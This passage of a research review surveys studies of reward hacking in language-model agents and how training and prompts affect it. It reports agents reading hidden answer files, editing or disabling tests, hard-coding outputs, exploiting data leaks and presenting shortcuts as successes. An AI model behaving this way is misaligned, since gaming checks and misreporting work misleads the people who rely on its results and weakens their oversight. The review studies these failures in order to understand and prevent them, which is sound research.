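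The paper is weaker evidence for a law of less work. The trained model wrote about four times as much as before, so it was not saving tokens. "Cost" here means how difficult a criterion is for the model to meet, which is close to learnability, and the paper argues that the costs differ without measuring them. The argument also explains only why a model would be indifferent between two criteria of equal value. A model that could meet both criteria would earn more than one that could meet only one, so explaining why the model learned the easy ones requires the further assumption that training improves performance on them faster.

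### A limited budget of effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a different reason why an agent might not do both. They adapt an economic model in which an employee with several duties neglects those that the employer cannot measure. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Any effort it puts into an unmeasured quality is unavailable for a measured one.

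The agent behaves as if it gives each quality an effective weight. If designers value quality $i$ at $w_i$ and the evaluation rewards it at $r_i$, the weight is

$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$$

for a measured quality and $(1-\lambda)w_i$ for an unmeasured one. Here $\lambda$ is the extent to which the evaluation, and not the designers' real aims, drives the agent's behaviour.

Suppose the designers want a program to pass the visible tests and be easy to maintain, and they value each quality at 1. The evaluation rewards only the first, also at 1, and $\lambda = 0.8$, so the effective weights are 1 and 0.2. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort put into it, the agent's best division of effort is proportional to the squares of the weights. It therefore puts about 96 per cent of its effort into the tests and 4 per cent into maintainability. The designers would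 have preferred an even split, and they lose about 17 per cent of the value it would have given them.

Wang and Huang prove that some neglect of this kind is unavoidable whenever the budget is limited, the evaluation is incomplete and $\lambda$ is above zero. They call their axioms undeniable, but the proof also assumes that the agent behaves as if it maximises this particular objective. They present no experiments.

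Their model also leaves out the most important feature of a tie by assuming that more effort always improves a measured quality and so always earns more reward. When a set of tests returns only 1 or 0, further effort on the tests earns nothing once they all pass, and effort on maintainability no longer reduces the reward. If the agent has any budget left and $\lambda$ is below 1, the same reasoning implies that it should use the rest on what the designers want. The model predicts that unmeasured work will be neglected when it competes with measured work for effort, which is different from a choice between two complete solutions that earn the same reward.

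The most distinctive prediction is that evaluation will cover a smaller share of the relevant qualities as an agent gains tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one quality to evaluate, and that pairs of tools add more because their uses interact. If each tool and each pair adds one quality, 10 tools create 55 qualities, 20 create 210 and 100 create 5,050. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool would cover 91 per cent of them with 10 tools, 48 per cent with 20 and 10 per cent with 100.

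Wang and Huang add that an evaluator that returns a single score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated it is. That seems too strong, because a single score can depend on many qualities at once. Under a grouped rubric, for example, a response earns no reward if it fails any of several criteria. Wang and Huang suggest testing their prediction by giving the same model progressively more tools and measuring whether the unevaluated parts of its work get worse.

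## What language-model agents do when a shortcut is optional

Several recent experiments give language-model agents a task they can do honestly and an optional shortcut, then count how often the agents take the shortcut. Some test models whose parameters are fixed, and so measure tendencies from earlier training. Others continue training the model and record whether it learns to use the shortcut.

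The shortcut and honest work rarely earn exactly the same reward. The shortcut usually earns a better score, or earns it more reliably, so an agent might take it for the score alone. Differences between agents are more informative, because if two models face the same task and shortcut but choose differently, the task's reward and the effort it requires cannot fully explain the choice.

### Shortcuts in the data

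In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write programs that make predictions from a table of data. Each agent repeatedly edited its program and scored it on a public test set until time ran out. The researchers then scored the final program on a held-out set the agent had never seen. Each of the three tasks contained a shortcut that improved the public score but not the held-out one.

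In the first task, each row of the table belonged to an entity, such as a user or a device, and listed 50 measurements. The number to predict depended partly on the measurements and partly on an arbitrary offset for each entity. The same entities appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could estimate an entity's offset from its training rows. The measurements accounted for about 40 per cent of the variance, the offsets for 40 per cent and noise for 20 per cent. Even a perfect predictor that used only the measurements would therefore have a typical error of $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77 standard deviations. Estimating each offset by averaging over the entity's four training rows would reduce this to about 0.5, but would not help with the new entities in the held-out set.

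In the second task, each public test row had near-copies in the training data with exactly the same answer. An agent that found them could reduce its error to zero, while an honest predictor could not get below 0.8. In the third task, the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could score high. The right response was to accept an accuracy of about 50 per cent.

Prasad and colleagues ran seven models about 180 times each. In half of the runs, they gave the agent a validity rule against relying on leaks between the training and test data. Two language models judged whether each final program was a reward hack.

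| Model | All runs | Ordinary prompt | With validity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All models | 57.1% | 60.2% | 54.0% |

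Agents took no shortcut in the remaining 42.9 per cent of runs, but this figure overstates their restraint because it includes the coin-flip task, where the judges found hacking in only 16.3 per cent of runs. In the two tasks with something real to learn, 77.5 per cent of runs were hacks. Kimi K2.5's low hacking rate is also misleading, because the model recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs.

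The hacking figures cover more than deliberate cheating, because the judges' instructions included programs that relied on a shortcut as a result of ordinary optimisation. For example, a standard method that predicts each row from the most similar training rows would benefit from the near-copies even if the agent had not noticed them.

The models differed widely on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 used the shortcut in at least 98 per cent of runs on both tasks with a real signal, while GPT-5.4 used it in about 76 per cent of runs on the entity task and 66 per cent on the near-copies task. The models ran in different agent software, but moving GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the same software did not change their rates significantly.

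Effort may explain some differences between versions of a task. The overall hacking rate fell from 70.7 per cent with 100 rows of data to 47.9 per cent with 100,000. The smallest version of the entity task had only 20 entities, too few to work out how 50 measurements affect the answer, so honest prediction was very hard. More data made honest prediction easier, but hacking on this task did not steadily decline. This may be because looking up an entity by its identifier is equally easy at any size, while finding near-copies among 80,000 training rows takes more computation.

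### What the agents recognised

The number of agents that knew they were using a shortcut depends on what counts as knowing. Prasad and colleagues had another language model classify what the agents wrote about their methods in the 681 runs that both judges had labelled as hacks.

| What the agent wrote | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Questioned the method's validity | 16.6% |
| Described the shortcut but presented it as a successful method | 42.7% |
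| Mentioned only general concerns about overfitting or generalisation | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness | 6.8% |
| Wrote nothing usable | 0.9% |

The first three rows add up to 92.4 per cent of runs, the paper's broadest measure of awareness. But the third row covers general concern about overfitting, which is weak evidence that an agent had noticed this shortcut, because people who build predictive models routinely mention overfitting. The first two rows, which add up to 59.3 per cent, are better evidence. Only the first row, 16.6 per cent, supports the stronger claim that agents submitted work they considered invalid.

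Models also described the same behaviour differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a success in 77.9 per cent of its hacks and questioned its validity in 1.1 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 43.2 and 34.7 per cent. An agent that reports its lookup table as a success may not classify it as cheating. The ordinary prompt set the lowest error as the goal and did not forbid using the identifiers.

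### When honest work gets harder

A more direct way to test the role of effort is to make the honest route harder while leaving the shortcut unchanged. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data, analysing logs and speeding up code. In one log-analysis task, the honest route took about eight tool calls. An agent using OpenAI's o3 instead used two tool calls to find the grader's index of answers and copy it.

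Each job had a standard and a hard version with the same shortcuts available. Successful runs that used no shortcut took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. Every model took shortcuts more often on the hard versions. The rate rose from 0 to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3, and from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

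This is what theories of effort predict. However, the hard versions also had tighter time and memory limits and more hidden checks, so honest attempts probably failed more often. That difference alone would favour the shortcut, even if the agent faced no penalty for extra work.

Agents often cited efficiency in their written reasoning. One wrote that checking an index first would be much faster than scanning hundreds of megabytes of logs. Such remarks suggest that effort affects what agents choose, although a model's written reasons may not reflect what determined its choice.

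Effort doesn't explain why some models in this benchmark used exploits more often than others, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 completed similar shares of the standard jobs, 86.2 and 87.9 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never used an exploit, while o3 used one in 11.8 per cent of cases. So o3 probably didn't exploit more simply because it found the jobs much harder.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found a similar effect of difficulty in text-based games and puzzles. They placed files containing the solution, or game code with an exploitable bug, where the agent could find them. Software recorded whenever the agent read the solution or used the bug, so no judge had to decide what counted as a hack. Most models hacked more as the games got harder, for example when the word game Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six, or when the Tower of Hanoi had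 seven disks (at least 127 moves) instead of three (at least 7 moves).

They also varied how hard the Wordle solution was to find. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the next, the agent had to list the contents of its home folder to find it. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the solution in every run at the easiest level and in none at any harder level. Listing a folder takes a single command, so the extra effort can hardly explain such a large change. More likely, these models used a shortcut when the prompt pointed it out but did not look for one themselves.

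In two-player games, Roth and colleagues put two files in the same folder. One revealed the opponent's private instructions, and anything the agent wrote to the other appeared in the opponent's prompt. On average, the 12 models read the first file in 17.5 per cent of trials but wrote to the second in only 3.8 per cent. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 60 and 5.7 per cent. The files were equally easy to reach, and writing a sentence takes little more effort than reading one. The models may have been more reluctant to interfere with an opponent than to spy on one, or they may have been slower to see how interference could help.

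A model's use of one shortcut did not predict its use of another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the hidden solutions in 1.8 per cent of trials but exploited the bugs in 36 per cent. A single score for a model's tendency to avoid effort or to cheat would not capture these differences.

### Two models with the same pretraining

Some of the differences between models come from their training. The clearest comparison in Thaman's benchmark is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and pretraining. V3 then learned mainly from example responses, while R1-Zero had reinforcement learning without that step first. V3 used an exploit in 0.6 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four types of job, by 11.7 to 15.1 percentage points.

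Reinforcement learning may not have caused the whole increase, because the rest of the two models' training after pretraining also differed. Thaman calls the comparison observational. The comparison also doesn't measure the model before either kind of training. If that model already exploited 10 per cent of jobs, most of the gap would come from V3's training suppressing the behaviour. If it almost never did, reinforcement learning would be the more likely cause.

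The same pattern appears at other companies. GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9 per cent, while the models OpenAI trained to reason, mainly by reinforcement learning, had rates of 6.8 to 11.8 per cent. These models also differ in many other ways. The Claude 4.5 models never exploited a standard job, though Thaman classes them among the models whose training combined reinforcement learning with other methods. The rest of a model's training can apparently offset most of any effect that reinforcement learning has.

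### What instructions change

Adding a sentence to the prompt can change whether agents take a shortcut, even when the work and the shortcut stay the same. The effect ranges from almost nothing to eliminating the behaviour, so effort alone does not determine the choice.

Prasad and colleagues used a validity rule that explicitly prohibited duplicated data and overlapping entities, but it reduced hacking by only 6.2 percentage points overall. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the reduction, and the apparent increase for DeepSeek V4 Pro could easily be chance. Among 552 matched pairs of runs, the agent hacked only without the rule in 55 pairs and only with it in 27.

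The rule had a larger effect on what agents wrote. Among pairs where the agent hacked under both prompts, the rule raised the share in which the agent questioned its method's validity from 9.7 to 26.5 per cent. Asking agents to assess the validity of every experiment did not reduce hacking either. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, 56.3 per cent were hacks with these assessments and 55.6 per cent without them.

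In the games that Roth and colleagues used, telling models not to hack lowered the hacking rate for all five models tested, though not to zero. Raising the stakes had little effect. Claude and Gemini models even hacked less when the prompt threatened to replace them or punish them for losing.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) used theories from criminology to test the effect of pressure more systematically. They gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no program that followed the specification could pass all five. The agent could still follow the specification and report the faulty test. Ozer and Nti counted it as cheating if the agent edited the tests or changed its program to satisfy the faulty one.

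Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent. Ozer and Nti later added Gemini 3.6 Flash, which cheated every time, and Kimi K3, which cheated in 69 per cent.

They had preregistered the predictions that pressure would increase cheating and that a note about a human auditor would reduce it. Both effects went in the expected direction, but neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Analyses they had not planned in advance gave more detail.

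| Change to the prompt | Models compared | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated failure and criticism | GPT-5.6, Qwen, DeepSeek | 68% | 86% |
| Threat of shutdown | GPT-5.6, Qwen, DeepSeek | 68% | 67% |
| Note about a human auditor | GPT-5.6 | 97% | 75% |
| Note about a human auditor | Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Note about a human auditor | DeepSeek | 67% | 63% |
| Note about a human auditor | Qwen | 68% | 70% |
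| Specification takes priority over tests | The five models that had cheated | 88% | 0% |

The last change eliminated cheating in all seven models. It was an instruction to leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, with a statement that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. The change therefore both forbade the shortcut and made honest reporting count as success. Without it, agents knew only that the task would be accepted if every test passed.

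This may also explain why the validity rule in the data tasks was so much weaker. The programming agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97 per cent of the attempts in which they cheated, so they usually only needed to know which instruction took priority. The data agents had to work out for themselves that their method relied on a leak, and then accept a worse score.

The programming tasks also show that a shortcut can take more work than the honest route. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote a correct search program, then added a special case to satisfy the faulty test, which took more code than letting the test fail. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation took a much more laborious, unauthorised route. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated it in August.

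Models' answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to these choices. Ozer and Nti also described workplace dilemmas to seven models and asked whether they would take a shortcut. When answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 cases. When told to imagine having human impulses, they chose it in 64 of 700, and each increase in pressure raised the odds by 40 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in its 200 dilemmas, but it cheated in 103 of its 120 programming attempts.

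Where a sentence appears in a conversation can matter as much as what it says. On a questionnaire about taking a small reward now or a larger one later, a sentence about pressure made models 2.8 times as impatient when it began a new conversation and 12.6 times as impatient when it followed an earlier set of answers. Ozer and Nti suggest that models treat a repeated question as a request for a different answer. An agent responding to pressure may also be guessing what the user wants, much as Yang and colleagues' model searched the web in response to an irrelevant tag.

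### Repetition after the first hack

An agent's context also includes its own past behaviour. To test how that behaviour influences later choices, Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the earlier games kept in context. In each game, a hidden file contained the solution. They ran 20 sequences with each of three models, GPT-5-codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two other models never hacked in this set-up.

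The models often played several games, including wins and losses, before their first hack. After that, they almost always hacked again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive" and take the repetition as evidence that it is deliberate.

The models' parameters did not change between games, so this was not reinforcement learning. A simpler explanation is that finding the file made the next hack easier. An agent that had already found the file would know where to look, so it would use the file again even if it cared only about saving effort. In one example, Gemini considered whether the file that had helped in the previous game would work in the new one.

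Comparing games with and without an earlier hack can also exaggerate how much the first hack affects later games. Suppose an agent happens to explore the files in half of the sequences and hacks in 90 per cent of the games in those sequences, but never hacks in the other half. It hacks in 45 per cent of games overall and in 90 per cent of games that follow a hack. The second rate is higher because hacks occur only in sequences where the agent explored the files, not because the first hack changed its behaviour.

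An experimenter could move the file between games to see whether agents still look for it when the old location no longer works. The experimenter could also tell some agents the location without letting them use it first. If agents that had already hacked were still more likely to hack than agents with the same information, that would be better evidence of a habit.

### Learning a shortcut while honest answers still pay

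Training experiments can show how a model comes to prefer a shortcut. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on an arithmetic game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each model received a problem file and a test file, and could edit both. It earned the main reward if the test passed, whether it had solved the problem, changed the target or disabled the test. The researchers separately checked whether the answer was correct.

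Solving the arithmetic task and cheating by disabling the test had the same maximum reward. Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at arithmetic, even though cheating would have taken only a small edit.

The researchers then gave the models that had not cheated some examples from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to imitate before reinforcement learning. They kept all the examples that passed the test, and about 190 of the 15,599 (1.2 per cent) contained hacks. This was enough to make most of the models learn to cheat during reinforcement learning. One Qwen model with 7 billion parameters then cheated in more than 96 per cent of its answers. When the researchers removed the hacks from its examples and repeated the training, it hardly ever cheated.

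The hack took the same effort in both cases. The examples seem to have changed how likely the model was to try it, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the hack, as the learnability account predicts. The examples probably also influenced which hack the model learned. The 7-billion-parameter model almost always disabled the test, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat without examples changed the problem instead. The two models also differed in size, so the examples may not be the only reason.

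Llama 3.1 8B, however, still hardly ever cheated after imitating the same examples. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain this, but they did not test that explanation.

A model can also learn a hack that it almost never tries at first. In a coding environment from December 2025, Qwen3-4B earned a reward for solving programming problems, but it could also earn the reward by replacing the function that checked its answer. Before training, the model attempted this in only 0.09 per cent of its responses, which is about one attempt every four training steps at 256 responses per step. It still learned the hack within about 100 steps in every run.

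After training, the model replaced the checking function to pass off a wrong answer in 79 per cent of responses. In another 14 per cent, it replaced the function even though its answer was correct, which did not increase the reward. The model could not be sure that its answer was correct, so it may have tampered with the check in case it was wrong. Tampering may also have become a habit that no longer depended on whether the answer was right.

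The problems were medium or hard, so a small model would often have failed without the hack. This may be why the model learned to cheat when most models in the arithmetic game did not, but the two environments differ in too many ways to be sure.

Other researchers have struggled to get models to learn hacks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploitable check. Some exploits required only a particular phrase in a comment, while others were hard even for strong open models. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed.

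### Techniques and dispositions

A model that has learned to disable one test may have learned only that technique, or it may have learned a broader tendency to take shortcuts. If the tendency is broader, the model would try other shortcuts when that technique stops working.

Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and used another language model to identify which of the programs that passed the visible tests had done so by cheating. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of passing programs that were hacks rose from 3 per cent before any of the additional training to 38 per cent afterwards. For a Qwen model specialised in coding, it rose from 4 to 41 per cent. In the arithmetic game, the models had learned to change the test or the problem, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected outputs into their programs. Khalifa and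 colleagues therefore conclude that the models had transferred a disposition to cheat rather than a specific technique.

The two techniques may be more closely related than this suggests. In the arithmetic game, many models learned to make the test return "true" whatever the answer. On HumanEval, a program also counted as a hack if it returned a fixed value such as "true". Some of the transfer could therefore have come from models doing the same thing in a different file.

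The measure could also rise if a model got worse at honest programming. Suppose 60 honest programs and 2 hacks pass the tests, so about 3 per cent of the passing programs are hacks. If only 10 honest programs pass after training, the same 2 hacks make up 17 per cent. This probably doesn't explain the whole increase, but counting the hacks among all attempts would be a useful check.

EleutherAI researchers measured models' ability to find exploits separately from their tendency to use them. They trained models to imitate 13 types of exploit, then tested them on 13 other types. When prompted to find exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35 per cent of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25 per cent, while Qwen used fewer than 5 per cent.

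The two models were equally good at finding new exploits when asked, and the examples and test problems were the same. Their different behavior when not asked is therefore good evidence of a disposition that varies between models. Training on the examples mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. As an exception, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B could replace part of the program with a mock version only after training.

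In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (August 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, by reinforcement learning on a wide range of coding tasks with loopholes. Both models learned to hack without first being given examples or descriptions of the hacks. GPT-OSS often wrote that it was going to cheat before doing so, while Kimi never stated this explicitly, but this difference does not show whether their motives differed.

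The researchers also added strong instructions against hacking partway through training. The hacking rate and the reward fell for a while, then recovered, and the models' written reasoning never mentioned the instructions. An instruction may therefore have less influence on a model that has earned reward by ignoring it.

On new tasks, the trained models hacked more than they had before training, and sometimes invented new exploits. One did long calculations in advance so that they would not count towards its measured running time. But the models missed other loopholes that seemed obvious to the researchers, and often stopped after trying the first exploit they came up with. In a maze task, they rarely looked for the file that defined the reward, but exploited it when they found it.

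Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a broad set of techniques and a slight preference for using them, rather than a general drive to maximise reward. This is a weaker kind of transfer than Khalifa and colleagues describe. The maze results would also fit if the models were willing to exploit almost any loophole they knew about but had not learned to search for unfamiliar ones. Researchers could test this by telling a model about an unfamiliar loophole and letting it choose whether to use it.

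Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a slight penalty for long responses during training may have discouraged the models from searching for loopholes. If so, the penalty made them less likely to hack in unfamiliar situations, because finding a loophole takes effort.

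## Cases in which the theories predict different choices

A loophole that is hard to find may be easy to use. A theory based on the effort of finding a solution can therefore predict a different choice from one based on the effort of using it. These predictions can differ widely, as they do for the coding agent with four ways to pass its tests.

Suppose the agent trains on 1,024 equally common programming problems, each with three visible tests, and can earn a reward of 1 in any of four ways. It can solve the problem (A) by reasoning at length and writing a program. It can hard-code the outputs (B) by writing a small table of the three expected values. It can alter the check (C) by making the same single edit on every problem and submitting nothing else. It can copy the answer (D) by opening a file that contains it and retyping the contents as its own program.

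The table ranks the solutions under each account, from most favoured (1st) to least favoured. It is illustrative, and all its figures are assumptions.

| Account | A: solve | B: hard-code | C: alter the check | D: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1st: 20% of untrained responses pass this way | 2nd: 2% | 4th: 0.01% | 3rd: 0.5% |
| Cue salience | 1st: the problem statement opens the prompt | 2nd: the tests follow the statement | 3rd: the prompt only names the test script | 4th: the prompt does not mention the answer file |
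| Description length | 4th: 100,000 bits | 3rd: 2,000 bits | 1st: 200 bits | 2nd: 400 bits |
| Tokens | 4th: 2,000 | 2nd: 150 | 1st: 30 | 3rd: 400 |
| Policy complexity | Joint 2nd: 10 bits | Joint 2nd: 10 bits | 1st: 0 bits | Joint 2nd: 10 bits |

Starting probability is used as a proxy for learnability, which assumes that practice on one problem helps with the next equally for all four solutions. The description lengths are for a scripting language that can read and write files but has no commands for solving programming problems. Policy complexity is calculated with the response text as the action.

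Altering the check uses 0 bits because the agent does the same thing whatever the problem. It is also the solution the agent is least likely to try. With 256 responses per training step, the agent would alter the check about once in 39 steps, while about 51 responses in every step would earn reward by solving the problem. Copying takes only two actions, opening the file and retyping its text, but the text is different for every problem. Copying therefore uses $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits, the same as solving.

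Small changes to the set-up would change the rankings in the table. If the agent copied the file with the same command on every problem, D would also use 0 bits. With 300 visible tests instead of three, hard-coding would take about 15,000 tokens, more than any other solution. On harder problems, the agent might solve only 0.1 per cent of them at first, and hard-coding would then have the highest starting probability.

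### Costs named after the choice

B, hard-coding, doesn't come first in any row of the table, so all five accounts would be wrong if the agent learned it. Someone who already knew the result could still make it fit by adding the ranks for starting probability and tokens. B then has the lowest total (4, against 5 for A and C and 6 for D), which makes hard-coding the "easiest" solution overall. The same person could have explained C by its few tokens or A by its familiarity, so calling a solution "easiest" after seeing the result doesn't predict what the agent will learn.

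Explaining a result as the "path of least resistance" can easily become circular. Sanyal and colleagues did make a prediction, because they ranked their response formats by complexity before training. But they also found that the policy had to move far from its starting point to reach the shortcut, and they explain this by describing the path of least resistance as "the path carved by the most powerful and stable gradient signal". Training amplifies whatever has the strongest gradient, so this description will fit whichever format wins unless someone measures each format's gradient before training.

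To avoid this, researchers have to specify the cost, measure it for every solution in the untrained agent, and record which solution they predict the agent will choose. The prediction is most useful when another theory predicts a different choice.

### A hack that is simple to describe but hard to find

Suppose the check accepts any file with a particular six-letter word in a comment, even if the file contains nothing else. The rule for using this hack is short, the response takes few tokens, and it is the same for every problem, so theories based on description length, effort and policy complexity all predict that the agent will choose the hack. But before training, the agent writes the word in only one response in a million and solves 20 per cent of the problems honestly, so a theory based on starting probability predicts honest work.

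In 300 steps of 256 responses, the word would appear at least once in about 7 per cent of runs. If the agent learned the hack much more often than that, the starting probability would not have determined the outcome. If the agent kept solving the problems, this would refute the claim that training produces the shortest of the solutions that earn the same reward, wherever it starts. It would not refute the weaker claim that training favours the shortest of those the agent tries. Testing that claim requires making the agent try the hack.

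### A hack that needs a different output for each task

Now suppose all 1,024 problems ask for the same thing, such as converting dates from one format to another, but show different examples. The same correct program passes on all of them, so the intended solution uses 0 bits. Hard-coding needs a different table for each problem, so it uses 10 bits. The untrained agent hard-codes successfully in 20 per cent of its responses and writes the correct program in 2 per cent.

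If the agent kept hard-coding, that would be evidence against policy compression as an account of how it learns. If it switched to the single program, its starting probabilities would have been a poor guide to its eventual choice. Learnability in the broader sense might still explain the switch, because each success with the program makes the agent more likely to use it on all the other problems, while a table of outputs works for only one. To test this explanation, researchers could reward only one solution at a time and measure how quickly the agent learns it.

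In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3 models on programming problems in which a program earned full reward by passing either the full set of tests or just the examples shown in the prompt. Among the untrained models' responses that passed only the examples, flawed attempts at a real solution were relatively common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate during training.

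This result counts against predicting the choice from starting frequency alone. Success rates may explain it, since hard-coded programs pass the examples nearly every time and flawed ones pass only by luck. The prompt also asked for the most minimalist code that passed the examples, which may have contributed. The result doesn't test the role of policy complexity, because both behaviours require a different program for each problem.

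### A hack that takes more steps than honest work

Suppose the honest solution takes 5 tool calls, while the hack takes 40 because the agent has to search 40 folders for fragments of the expected output. The search is a simple loop, so the hack has the shorter description. The effort theory predicts that the agent will choose the honest solution, while the description-length theory predicts that it will choose the hack.

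If the two solutions started out equally common and equally successful, an agent that usually chose the hack would refute the law of less work, at least for that kind of training, and an agent that usually chose honest work would refute the preference for short descriptions. Choosing honest work would support the law of less work only if both solutions really earned the same reward. Discounting would favour the honest solution because it is shorter. So would a 1 per cent chance that each call ruins the attempt, which would give success rates of about 95 per cent for the honest solution and 67 per cent for the hack. In either case, the higher reward would be enough to explain a preference for the honest solution.

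### Changing one cost at a time

The cleanest way to test whether a drawback such as effort affects an agent's choice of shortcut is to vary it while keeping the reward and the starting probability the same. For example, researchers could make a hack work only after 0, 10 or 20 harmless extra commands, then fine-tune the agent so that it starts out using each version equally often and with equal success. If the agent then chose honest work over the hack more often when the hack took more commands, effort itself would be affecting its choice.

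Existing experiments come close to distinguishing the theories but usually change something else too. Thaman made honest work harder, as did Roth and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues made a loophole harder to use, but these changes probably also affected how often an attempt succeeded. Wu and Sims directly varied the penalty for using information, but in tasks where simpler policies earned less reward.

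Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments that come closer to testing the effect of starting probability. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for including a particular word, which was different in each run.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Training steps until half the stories had it |
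|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The learnability account predicts exactly this order, and even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 per cent by step 100. But the starting figures for the rarest words are unreliable. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640, so the starting figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story.

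The words also differed in how much they changed the rest of the story, not just in frequency. Fitting "Tuesday" into a forest story shifted the frequencies of nine other words that the researchers were tracking by more than 5 percentage points, while rewarding "copper" had almost no such effect. A story with the rewarded word also earned more than an equally good story without it, so the experiment didn't test a tie in reward.

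In related runs, Prime Intellect kept the hidden word the same and varied the visible task. Using the word became the model's dominant strategy after 38 steps when the visible reward was almost impossible to earn, and after 77 steps when the model could steadily improve at the task. An experimenter who varies how difficult a hack is therefore also has to keep the intended solution equally easy to learn across runs.

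### Starting with every solution equally common

Researchers can remove differences in starting probability by fine-tuning the agent on examples of each solution before reinforcement learning, until it produces each one successfully at the same rate. This also removes any difference in description length as measured by the agent's own probabilities, since that length depends only on the starting probability. Any remaining preference must come from something else, such as length in tokens, policy complexity or how well practice transfers between problems.

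The test needs many runs because an early lucky success can decide the outcome under ordinary policy gradient, so each run may end with a strong preference due entirely to chance. Even with no real preference, one solution or the other would win at least 15 of 20 runs about 4 per cent of the time. Researchers should report how often each solution won, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results with different seeds also suggest.

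The timing of hacking also varies. Deng and colleagues recorded when hacks first made up half of the responses in each of 325 training runs. A policy that hacked more before training did not always reach that point sooner. When they used five runs to estimate the median time for five others with identical settings, the average error was 23.5 per cent. The exploit a model favours also depends on the base model. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same evaluator and the same three exploits, and the models did not all come to favour the same one.

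### A test with deliberately unequal seeding

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used seeding to compare three predictions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging the answers. The judges they tested sometimes accepted worthless responses, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers took 14 types of worthless response from earlier studies and measured how often each judge accepted an example of each type.

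They then mixed these responses into the model's fine-tuning examples. Each type made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions so that every type had each share once. This changed how common each type was while the judge's tendency to accept it stayed the same.

The predictions used how often the model produced each type at the start, how often the judge accepted it, or the product of the two, which the researchers call exposure. If one type makes up 4 per cent of responses and the judge accepts half of them, about 5 responses of that type earn reward in a step of 256. If another type makes up 1.2 per cent of responses and the judge accepts 90 per cent of them, fewer than 3 earn reward in the same step.

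In the main experiment, 12 of 36 runs ended up exploiting the judge. In six further runs, the researchers seeded only two types of response, chosen so that the prediction based on exposure differed from one of the simpler predictions. They recorded their predictions for these six runs before training.

| Prediction based on | Correct first exploit in the 12 main runs | Correct first exploit in the 6 two-type runs |
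|---|---|---|
| Starting frequency alone | 2 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 | 2 |
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |

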